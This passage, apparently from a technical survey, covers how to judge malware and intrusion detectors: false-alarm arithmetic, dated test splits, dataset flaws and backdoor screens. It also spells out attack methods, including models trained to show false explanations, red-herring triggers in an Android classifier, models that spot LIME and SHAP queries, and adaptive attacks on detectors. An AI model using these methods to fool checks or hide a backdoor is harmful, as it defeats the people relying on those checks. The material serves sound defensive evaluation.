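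The worst choice is to retrain the classifier on evasive malware using its own benign predictions as labels. Any automatic update that uses confident predictions as labels risks doing this, since Li and colleagues found that confidence is unreliable for evasive malware.

Some groups will still be ambiguous after all five checks. The company can leave them out of the training data while it keeps scanning new files of the same kind in a sandbox. If the retrained copies show no shortcut, it can admit a few of the files and repeat the comparison before adding more. If they show one, the company can add malware with the same feature values, labelled malicious, or drop one of the features, and then check that the shortcut is gone.

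## Judging whether a reported detection rate would hold in deployment

Whether a company can use a detector depends largely on how many alarms its analysts would have to triage. Papers rarely give that number, but a reader can usually calculate it from the figures provided.

### From a false-positive rate to a day's alarms

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, and 10 of them are evasive. Its detector catches 95% of evasive files (its recall) and has a 1% false-positive rate.

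- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000 a day.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of files that are evasive, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Higher recall barely helps here, because a detector that caught all 10 evasive files would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

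For one alarm in ten to be real, the company can have at most nine false alarms for each true one, or 85.5 a day. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0086%, or one clean file in 11,700.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0086% | 86 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

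Even one in ten would mean 95 alarms a day, slightly more than the 80 samples a day an average company can label, according to an estimate cited by Barbero and colleagues. Automated follow-up could handle more alarms. If a sandbox run takes five minutes, 10,000 alarms a day would need about 35 sandboxes running around the clock, which a large security company might accept.

A small test set can't confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.0086%. Sharma and colleagues tested their traffic detector on 10,000 clean flows, and a detector with that rate would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. That limit is 0.03% for 10,000 inputs. To confirm a rate of 0.0086%, the company would need about 35,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. The 0.45% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured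 would produce about 4,500 false alarms per million clean flows.

### Balanced test sets

On a test set with equal numbers of evasive and clean files, the detector in the example would have 99% precision. A paper could truthfully report that figure, even though only one alarm in 1,050 would be real in deployment.

If a paper reports only precision P and recall R, the reader can recover the false-positive rate from the make-up of the test set:

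$$F=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{\text{evasive test inputs}}{\text{clean test inputs}}$$

A detector with 98% precision and 95% recall on a balanced set has a false-positive rate of 1.9%, or about 19,000 false alarms per million clean files.

The same problem affects ordinary malware classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a Drebin classifier built from a training set that was 90% malware. Its F1 score was 0.39 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.80 when malware made up 90%. The score was higher in the second test because there were fewer benign apps to misclassify, not because the classifier was better at finding malware.

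Kan and colleagues chose 10% as the realistic share of malware after finding estimates between 6% and 16% for Android apps. The share differs in other settings, and malware is the majority in records of program downloads, so an evaluation has to use the share found where the detector will be deployed.

### Why AUC can hide a useless detector

AUC averages performance over every possible false-positive rate, including rates that no company could tolerate. Consider two invented detectors:

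- Detector A ranks 90% of evasive files above every clean file and scatters the other 10% at random.
- Detector B ranks every evasive file above 90% of clean files, but scatters them at random among the remaining 10%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, A catches 90% of evasive files and B catches 0.1%. ML-LOO's result on CIFAR-100 looks much more like B's, with a high AUC but a recall of only 7%.

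*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that analysts could handle. Recall at one or two fixed low false-positive rates is easier to use, because it goes directly into the calculation above.

### What deleted training files cost

A false positive in training-data screening removes a clean file from the training set without raising an alarm. The harm appears later, when the retrained classifier runs on software similar to the removed files.

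A screen with a 1% false-positive rate deletes 3,000 of 300,000 clean benign files. Losing 3,000 random files would hardly affect the classifier, but screens tend to delete unusual ones. Suppose 400 of the 300,000 files belong to specialised dental-imaging software, and the screen deletes 380 of them. The retrained classifier might then wrongly flag 30% of such software instead of 1%. If this software is as rare in the test set, the overall false-positive rate would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, so readers couldn't tell from the paper's average that dental clinics would find their programs blocked.

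Makers and users of niche, regional, in-house or very new software are probably most at risk. They face this risk even when there is no attack. If an attacker poisons one update in a hundred, screening deletes clean files from the other 99 for no benefit.

A defender can measure the damage by running the screen on a separate set of clean files. The files it would have deleted are the ones at risk, so the defender should compare the classifier's false-positive rate on them with and without screening.

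### Training and test files from the same months

Many malware papers use ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The training data then includes files newer than the test files and probably some members of every malware family in the test set, advantages that a deployed classifier doesn't have.

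Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in the first version of *TESSERACT*, examined this problem with 129,000 Android apps. The extended version by Kan and colleagues uses 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. A realistic test has to meet three conditions:

- every training file is older than every test file;
- the malware and benign files in each test period come from the same period;
- the share of malware in the test matches the share in the wild.

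The second condition prevents a classifier from separating old apps from new ones by the Android functions available when each was written, which can happen when the malware and benign files come from different collections.

Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 under cross-validation. When Kan and colleagues trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month over the next four years, its score averaged 0.50, falling from about 0.75 in the first three months to 0.14 in the last three. A neural network with the same features scored 0.84 under cross-validation and averaged 0.49 over the four years. Kan and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers, although retraining is normal practice, so the early scores are a better guide than the four-year average for a company that retrains often.

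A reported detection rate is suspect if it comes from a random split or from an 80/20 split without dates. It is also suspect if the detector was tested only on the attacks it was trained on. ML-LOO, for example, failed on unfamiliar FGSM images.

Tuning and testing can overlap in subtle ways. Arp and colleagues warn, for example, against choosing an alarm threshold on the test data, because nobody can do that in deployment. They reviewed 30 papers published at leading security conferences over the preceding decade and found that 73% at least partly used information that wouldn't be available in practice. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults they looked for.

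They also showed how much a detection rate can depend on where the files came from. Drebin's recall was 96.4% when the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when both came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

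### Intrusion datasets that are too easy

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven popular intrusion datasets and found questionable design choices in all of them. They group the problems into six kinds:

- too little variety within an attack;
- features that give away the label without being part of the attack;
- unclear rules for what counts as an attack;
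- wrong labels;
- attacks that failed, for example because they targeted closed ports;
- variety that comes only from network faults such as lost packets.

In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel) separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues fooled every classifier they tested by making attack flows look like UDP traffic with normal time-to-live values. An attribution detector might also look excellent on this dataset, because the classifier would rely heavily on a few features and any successful evasion would have to change them.

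In CIC-IDS2017, all the denial-of-service attacks target one web page. A random forest with three simple features matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network that uses about 100 features. Another problem is that failed attacks produce many nearly identical flows, which a random split puts in both the training and test sets.

The dataset faults also affect the CADE results on drift. CADE's traffic experiment left the timestamp in the data, even though each attack took place within a short period. Flood and colleagues reran the experiment without the timestamp, on both the original data and a corrected version. The table gives the F1 score for each attack when that attack was left out of training.

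| Unseen attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, no timestamp | Corrected data, no timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

They describe performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original, which is too harsh for the last column. There, CADE still detects two of the three attacks almost perfectly, but it misses password guessing completely, so its average F1 score of 0.96 on traffic is not a reliable guide to its performance on other networks.

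Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and found that very few had checked the raw traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists the six problems in its account of current benchmarks, and points to MAWIFlow, a newer dataset with traffic from separate periods between 2011 and 2021. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) cites an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks.

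A quick check is to train a simple classifier on each feature alone. If one feature gives nearly perfect results and has no clear connection to the attack, a complicated detector's high score is very little evidence that it would work in deployment.

### Attacks that change impossible features

An attack can look more successful than it is when it is tested on edited feature vectors that no real flow could produce. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired their altered flows to obey protocol rules, the success rate at one attack strength fell from 63.7% to 51.5% for FGSM and from 74.6% to 58.8% for PGD.

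These reductions don't show how well a realistic attack could do at best. An attacker who searched only among valid flows might do better, and some of the repaired vectors might still be impossible to produce as real traffic.

A paper should therefore list the features the attack changed and say how many altered files or flows the researchers actually built and ran.

### Poison recall and attack success belong together

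Poison recall alone can't show whether a screen has removed a backdoor, because the poisoned files it misses may be enough to keep the backdoor working. If an attacker inserted 6,000 files, a screen with 95% recall leaves 300. At 99% recall, 60 remain, twice as many as Tian and colleagues needed for their strongest attack. Researchers have to retrain the classifier on the screened data and measure attack success again.

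Attack success rate alone can make an unusable classifier look good. For example, a classifier that labels every file malicious has an attack success rate of 0%. A paper therefore also needs to report the retrained classifier's false-positive rate and its recall on ordinary malware.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and found that many omit information needed to judge how a defence would perform in deployment. About 65% of the AI papers and 80% of the security papers reported attack success, but only 48% and 39% reported accuracy on clean data. About 58% considered an attacker who knew the defence, and roughly 5% reported how long the defence took to run. Over 73% used the small images in MNIST or CIFAR-10, and clean-label attacks were rare.

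Abad and colleagues then ran 15 published defences on image classifiers, with about 2,800 successful runs. On CIFAR-100, the undefended networks averaged about 80% accuracy without an attack. On the same clean data, spectral signatures reduced accuracy to 69%, and Metasift, another data screen, reduced it to 13%. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 64% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures. They explain that the poisoned samples the filter misses keep the backdoor active.

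The defences ranked very differently on ImageNet, which has far more images and 1,000 classes. Metasift kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1% for each of the three triggers tested, while every other defence either failed to stop the attack or made the classifier far less accurate. A company that chose a defence from the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected Metasift, the only one that worked on ImageNet.

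Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably underestimates some defences. Their experiments also can't show which defence is best for malware, but they give a strong reason to distrust a result from a single dataset or a single run. In ten repetitions of the same experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### Figures that a credible report contains

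- Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, with the number of clean inputs used to measure that rate.
- Expected false alarms per million inputs, and the assumed share of evasive inputs.
- The dates of the training and test data, with results for each period.
- Recall on kinds of attack that were missing from training.
- The score of a simple alternative, such as the best single feature or the classifier's own confidence.
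- The share of altered files or flows that still work.
- For a data screen, poison recall, the number of clean files deleted, and attack success before screening and after retraining.
- The classifier's performance on clean data when the defence runs without an attack, including its false-positive rate on the kinds of files the screen deletes.
- The attack success rate of an attacker who knows the defence.
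- The spread of results over repeated runs, and the running time.

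## How an attacker can shape explanations to pass the check

The detectors described so far use the explanation without checking whether it is trustworthy. But each explanation depends on a file, a trained model and usually some reference data, and an attacker who can change any of these may be able to change the explanation.

### Attackers who control only the input

An attacker with no access to the model or its training data can still choose what to submit, and research on images shows that this gives the attacker a lot of influence over the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek trace the first such attack to Ghorbani and colleagues, who altered an image in many tiny steps, each in the direction that changed the explanation most, while keeping the predicted class the same. *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) describes two later attacks.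 Dombrowski and colleagues made an image produce an explanation of their choice without changing its class. Zhang and colleagues changed the class while keeping the explanation close to the original, which is what an evader would want.

An attacker must compute each of these attacks separately for every input. The attacks also rely on small changes to many pixels, which have no equivalent in an app whose features are all yes or no. Boosted trees have no useful gradient for the attacker to follow.

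SHAP adds another restriction because its attributions must sum to a fixed total for a given score. If an app's malicious features contribute +3 to a linear model's score, an attacker who can only add features has to outweigh that +3 and can't remove it, so it will still appear in the full attributions. An analyst who reads only the top ten features is easier to fool, since ten added benign features with larger attributions would push every malicious feature off the list.

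### Attackers who control some of the training data

An attacker who uploads files to a threat feed can influence what the model learns, but not how the company trains it. Baniecki and Biecek list eight papers on manipulating explanations by poisoning data. In five of them, the attacker changes the data that the explanation method uses, for example through biased sampling. In the other three, the attacker changes the training data.

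Poisoning SHAP's reference data takes many files. In a linear model, an attacker would have to put a yes/no trigger feature into half of the reference files to halve that feature's attribution.

Attackers who can alter only the training data have demonstrated much less control over explanations than attackers who run the training. They get past explanation checks mainly by choosing natural triggers, such as the Combined trigger, so even a faithful explanation looks ordinary.

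*XRAND* (2023) warns that a service that returns SHAP values with its verdicts reveals which features matter most, and that attackers can use this to design backdoor triggers for malware classifiers. The paper proposes using differential privacy, which adds random noise to the explanations to limit what they reveal.

### Training a model to give a false explanation

An attacker who controls the whole training process can train the model to produce explanations of the attacker's choosing. Noppel and colleagues call the result an explanation-aware backdoor. The attacker might be a company that trains models for others, or an intruder who replaces a model already in use. The buyer of a finished classifier is probably at more risk than a company that trains its own.

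The attack starts from a normally trained model and continues training it on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. For each input x with label y, it minimises

$$L(x,y;\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual classification error. In the second term, h(x; θ) is the explanation that the model with parameters θ gives for x, r_x is the explanation the attacker wants, and d measures the difference between them. The weight λ sets how much the explanation matters compared with the label. When λ = 0, the attack is an ordinary backdoor attack.

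For a clean input, the label is correct and the target explanation is the one the original model gave, so both the verdict and the explanation should stay as they were. A triggered input gets the label the attacker wants, and its target explanation depends on the type of attack:

- In a red-herring attack, the target is an explanation that the attacker has picked to mislead the analyst.
- In full disguise, the target is the original model's explanation of the same input without the trigger.

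Someone who can only submit training samples can't add the second term, because the company chooses the loss function. In the attack on images, half of the samples in the extra training also carried the trigger, whereas the clean-label attacks typically poisoned 1% of the training data or less.

If the explanation is a gradient, training the network to change it requires second derivatives. This is an obstacle because many networks use ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, whose second derivative is zero. Noppel and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the extra training and restored ReLU afterwards, so the finished network's architecture didn't change.

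Full disguise makes sense for images, where an analyst may expect the explanation to highlight the main object. It is no use for malware, because a benign verdict explained by malicious features would immediately look suspicious. It also can't exactly reproduce the original SHAP values for the malware score, because they must sum to a different total when the verdict changes. A red herring can meet that requirement, so it is the type that matters for security classifiers.

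### Hiding a trigger from SentiNet and Februus

Noppel and colleagues tested full disguise on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger. Accuracy on clean images was 91.9% before the attack and between 90.9% and 91.9% after it. At least 99.8% of the triggered images from other classes were classified as the attacker's class.

They then tried to detect the triggered images with SentiNet, which pastes the region highlighted by Grad-CAM onto clean images and measures how the predictions change. For an ordinary backdoor, the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger scored 0.706 out of 1. For the disguised backdoors, it scored below 0.01, so SentiNet was cutting out the wrong part of the image.

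The preprint *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tests whether SentiNet's measurements still reveal a disguised backdoor by training a second classifier on them to separate triggered from clean inputs. This classifier was 97 to 99% accurate for ordinary backdoors and at most 66.4% accurate for disguised ones. The published version reports 99.4 to 100% and at most 65.0%. Guessing would score 50%. On equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, 65% accuracy means that the detection rate was only 30 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate, which is far too small a gap for a company that scans a million files a day.

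Februus, which cuts out the highlighted region and fills the gap, reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but disguised backdoors still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

These results contradict the earlier SentiNet and Februus papers, which suggested that an attacker couldn't hide a trigger from Grad-CAM without weakening the attack. The Februus tests only penalised the network for highlighting the trigger, whereas Noppel and colleagues trained it to reproduce a complete explanation, which apparently works much better.

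The same kind of backdoor can also hide an evasion attack. Noppel and colleagues trained a network to produce a false explanation whenever the trigger was present, then used PGD to make it mistake dogs for cats. PGD succeeded on 70.3% of the images without the trigger and on 65.7 to 68.3% of those with it. A run-time detector that relied on explanations would then check a pattern the attacker had chosen.

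### A red herring in an Android classifier

For malware, Noppel and colleagues used Drebin's features with a neural network in place of the original linear model. They trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without changing what it does. The addresses don't have to exist, because the feature extractor never runs the app.

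The target explanation listed the ten most common benign features in the dataset. The explanations were plain gradients. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score on ordinary apps | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision on ordinary apps | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall on ordinary apps | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| Attack success on triggered malware | Not reported | 1.000 |
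| Match between the top ten features and the chosen ones | Not reported | 0.999 |

In one example, the explanation's top features for a malicious app included permission to draw over other apps and a call that reads the phone's location from nearby cell towers. With the trigger added, the top features were ordinary items such as internet access and the entry that puts an app in the phone's menu. An analyst reading that list would have no reason to investigate further.

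The trigger didn't work on the original model, which detected 70.0% of the malware without the ten addresses and 70.2% with them. The whole effect therefore came from the manipulated training.

The F1 score is nearly unchanged, but the backdoored model raises more false alarms. Based on the precision and recall, it raised about 60 for every 100 malicious apps in the test set, compared with about 36 for the original model. Its higher recall and lower precision mean that it calls more benign apps malicious, although Noppel and colleagues say that it favours benign verdicts. A buyer who had tested a clean version might notice the difference, but most buyers would only ever see the backdoored one.

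A defender could catch this particular attack in other ways. The trigger consisted of the ten rarest addresses in the training data, so an app containing all of them would be an outlier for a detector that used raw feature values. Every triggered app also got nearly the same list of top features, which would be noticeable if the apps were otherwise unrelated. An attacker could probably avoid this repetition by using several triggers with different target explanations. Noppel and colleagues built four such triggers into one network on CIFAR-10.

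The Drebin experiment used neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients, so it isn't known whether the result would carry over to them. The attack wouldn't work on Drebin's original linear model, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. These weights are the same for every app, so a trigger can't change them.

### A false explanation often fools only one method

A backdoor trained to fool one explanation method generally doesn't fool another. Noppel and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that changed the explanation but not the predicted class. The table shows the mean squared error between the resulting explanation and the attacker's target. The explanations are scaled so that the error between two unrelated ones would be about 2. Relevance-CAM is a heatmap method that uses LRP.

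| Method the backdoor was trained to fool | Error when explained with gradients | Error with Grad-CAM | Error with Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Relevance-CAM | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The attacks on Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM each partly worked against the other method, which is unsurprising because both methods produce smooth heatmaps from a network's late layers. Neither attack worked against gradients.

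An attacker who knows which methods the defender will use can include all of them in the loss, as the last row shows. A red-herring version of this combined attack also succeeded on every triggered image, with errors below 0.05 for all three methods. The accuracies in that experiment are less reliable. Several exceed the original network's 91.9%, and all are whole percentages, so they may come from a small sample of images.

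According to the preprint, these backdoors change the network's parameters more than ordinary backdoors do, which is another possible weakness. The published version leaves this out. A defender would need the original network to measure the change, and a buyer rarely has it. Large changes also don't prove an attack, because ordinary retraining can produce them.

### Models that recognise an explainer's queries

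*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on methods that explain a model by querying it. LIME and KernelSHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which look artificial. The attacker therefore builds a model that checks whether each input looks real or artificial, then sends real inputs to a part that does what the attacker wants and artificial ones to a harmless part. Since the explainer mostly sends artificial inputs, its explanation describes the harmless part, which has almost no influence on real decisions.

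In a malware classifier, the hidden part could label every real file containing the trigger as benign, while the harmless part relies on ordinary features and ignores the trigger, so the explanation would assign the trigger little importance. The attacker has to supply the model, as with explanation-aware backdoors, but doesn't need to differentiate the explanation or train a neural network.

Calculating SHAP values exactly doesn't prevent this attack. Interventional TreeSHAP still depends on the model's output for inputs that mix features from different files, and the attacker's model is built to detect those inputs.

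A better response is to make the queries more realistic. Focused sampling does this, and Baniecki and Biecek list it among the published defences. For network traffic, the rule-aware explanations of El-Mahmoud and colleagues should also help, because their queries follow protocol rules and an attacker can't recognise them by looking for violations. The attacker might still find other signs, since a flow can follow every rule and still be unlike anything on the network.

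Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) show in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* that explanation-aware backdoors can also deceive explanation methods that use only a model's outputs.

### Comparing several explanation methods

Noppel and colleagues consider agreement among several explanation methods a particularly promising defence, because the attacks rarely transfer from one method to another. Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar result for manipulated inputs, where the average of several explanations resisted an attack aimed at one of them.

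Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't know which explanation methods a defender will use, and that fooling every possible method would probably take too much computation. But most defenders use one of a few popular methods, and the attack in the experiment fooled three at once. The defender can make the attack harder by choosing the methods after receiving the model and keeping the choice secret. The methods should also work in different ways, since a backdoor aimed at Grad-CAM may partly fool closely related methods.

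Explanation methods also disagree when no one has tampered with the model or the file. The defender should first measure how much the chosen methods differ on trusted files, using a trusted model, and investigate only files where the disagreement is unusually large. Otherwise, many alarms will come from ordinary differences between methods.

Adding noise was a much weaker defense. When Noppel and colleagues added random noise to the images, the network's accuracy on clean images started to fall long before the attack stopped working. They also averaged the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image, which made the false explanation slightly less accurate. Once they included this averaging in the attacker's loss, the attack was as effective as before.

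### Removing the layers' learned scaling

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) presents a defence specifically against these backdoors. It applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal values to keep them in a steady range. Once the network is trained, each batch normalisation layer uses a stored average and variance, then applies two learned numbers.

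Kadir and colleagues found that these learned numbers help carry the backdoor. Their defence, which needs no retraining, discards them and the stored averages, then normalises each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch of images.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The figures in the table are attack success rates with the defence. Without it, every attack listed succeeded 100% of the time.

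| Method the backdoor fools | CIFAR-10, red herring | CIFAR-10, full disguise | GTSRB, red herring | GTSRB, full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4% | 3% | 0% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relevance-CAM | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The explanations also recovered. For the red-herring attack on Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, the average error compared with the original explanation fell from 0.35 to 0.04.

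The defence is clearly weaker when the backdoor targets gradients, and the attack's low success rates make the defence look better than it is. In the CIFAR-10 full-disguise test, only 3% of triggered images were still assigned to the attacker's class, but the network classified only 41% of all triggered images correctly.

The findings also make the preprint's point about large parameter changes less useful to a defender. In networks with batch normalisation, Kadir and colleagues found that the main weights changed only slightly, and they warn that even a negligible change in the normalisation layers may be enough for an attack to work.

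An attacker who trains the model can leave out batch normalisation, which gives the defence proposed by Kadir and colleagues nothing to replace. When they attacked networks without it, both the red-herring and full-disguise attacks succeeded every time. They leave defending such networks to future work.

Kadir and colleagues also tested only image classifiers. The defence can't protect boosted trees, the most common kind of malware model, because they have no normalisation layers. In a neural malware classifier with these layers, the defence would make a file's verdict depend on the other files in its batch. Kadir and colleagues recommend batches of more than five images, and a company that scans files in bulk could easily use batches of that size. But an attacker who submitted many triggered files at once might fill most of a batch and shift the averages that the defence relies on, so the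 company would need to mix files from different sources.

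## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector may catch 99% of existing attacks only because none of them were designed to evade it. In an adaptive attack, such as an explanation-aware backdoor, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Adaptive tests became standard for image classifiers because so many defences with strong published results failed them between 2017 and 2020.

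### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Each relied on some property that adversarial images supposedly have and natural images lack. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to practise on a substitute trained on other data.
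- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, including its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than in their original tests, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because the attack algorithm was stronger. The perfect-knowledge attacker could evade all ten.

Gong and colleagues trained a second neural network to separate natural images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the attacks designed without regard to it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on it. Every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The detector had learned to recognize the output of one attack algorithm, and an attack aimed at both networks could avoid producing the patterns it detected.

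Detectors built on a second neural network were the least effective group in the study. Explanation-based detectors may share this weakness, because those of Fidel and colleagues and of Sharma and colleagues also use a second network, though it takes attributions as input instead of images.

The best of the ten detectors measured how much the classifier's output varied when random neurons were switched off. On colour photographs, the attacker had to make changes about five times larger to evade it, but people still couldn't see them.

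### Defences that only hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, meaning the gradient was missing, random or otherwise useless for working out how to change an image. Standard attacks therefore failed to find adversarial images that still existed.

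Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient by replacing each step that blocked it with a smooth approximation and averaging over any randomness. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One defence, which encoded pixel values as strings of zeros and ones, had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack when combined with training on adversarial images. The new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding.

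They also list signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attacker who can only query the model does better than one who has its parameters;
- random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Boosted trees have no useful gradient either, so a malware detector built on them could look robust for the same bad reason.

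### AmI, a detector based on interpretability

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is the closest of these cases to the attribution detectors. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reasoned that a face-recognition network should identify people by features such as the eyes and nose, and that adversarial images fool it through neurons that people can't interpret. AmI works as follows:

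1. Replace one feature in a photograph, such as the nose, with other people's, and list the neurons that change.
2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and list the neurons that hardly change.
3. Treat the neurons on both lists as the ones that represent noses.
4. After doing this for each feature, make a second copy of the network that strengthens all these neurons and weakens the rest.
5. Flag an image if the two networks disagree about who it shows.

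Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images across seven kinds of attack, with a false-positive rate of 9.91%. Feature squeezing, the method they compared it with, detected 55%. But feature squeezing was a weak baseline, because *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already described attacks that defeat it.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) answers its title question in a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini made an adversarial image that the original network misclassified with high confidence, without targeting AmI, and repeated this until AmI's second network gave the same label. He eventually got an undetected image every time, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate on the final images was 0%, lower than its false-positive rate.

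The high and low detection rates conflict less than they appear to. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI rejected roughly 97% of attempts. An attacker with a private copy of AmI can make these attempts unseen, while one who must submit each image to a live system would typically set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding. The AmI paper didn't include a threat model (a statement of what the attacker knows and can do), so readers couldn't tell which of these attackers AmI was meant to stop.

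In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) object that Carlini counted only images that AmI missed and used only the default value of β, a setting that affects how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. At the default of 60, they couldn't reproduce AmI's published results. AmI caught 19% of images from one patch attack, compared with 97% in the original paper. They matched the published figures by choosing β separately for different attacks, from 8 to 19. With β set to 5, AmI caught the few Carlini-style images it had missed at 60.

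This doesn't make AmI a reliable defence, because a defender can't adjust β to suit an attack that hasn't happened yet. Setting β to 5 also produces many false positives. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports that at this value AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face recogniser, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that hadn't. The attack also wasn't adapted to the new setting. Athalye and colleagues point out that if a defender modifies a defence after a test, an adaptive attack has to target the modified version.

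### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

By 2020, researchers tested nearly all the new defences they proposed against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. They found that many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

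One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how much the class scores move. It was supposed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that produced images robust to the noise, but it rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack still rewarded excessive confidence, which the detector could measure. They took an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its class scores matched that image's. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

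A good test of an attribution detector would be to alter malware until its attribution pattern resembles that of an ordinary benign file the detector accepts. The detector can't reject a close match without also rejecting the benign file.

### How to run an adaptive test

The evaluator first writes down what the attacker knows and can change. For an explanation-based detector, this includes the classifier, the attribution method, the reference data, the alarm threshold and the number of queries allowed. Athalye and colleagues say a convincing threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also advise against artificial limits on computing time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against attackers of several strengths, none of whom had the model's parameters. Such tests suit security products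 because real attackers often see only the product's verdicts.

The attack then needs one objective that covers both the classifier and the detector. For an altered file x', let f(x') be the malware score and s(x') the detector's anomaly score, with thresholds t_f and t_s. The attacker tries to minimise

$$L(x')=\max\bigl(0,\,f(x')-t_f\bigr)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\,s(x')-t_s\bigr)$$

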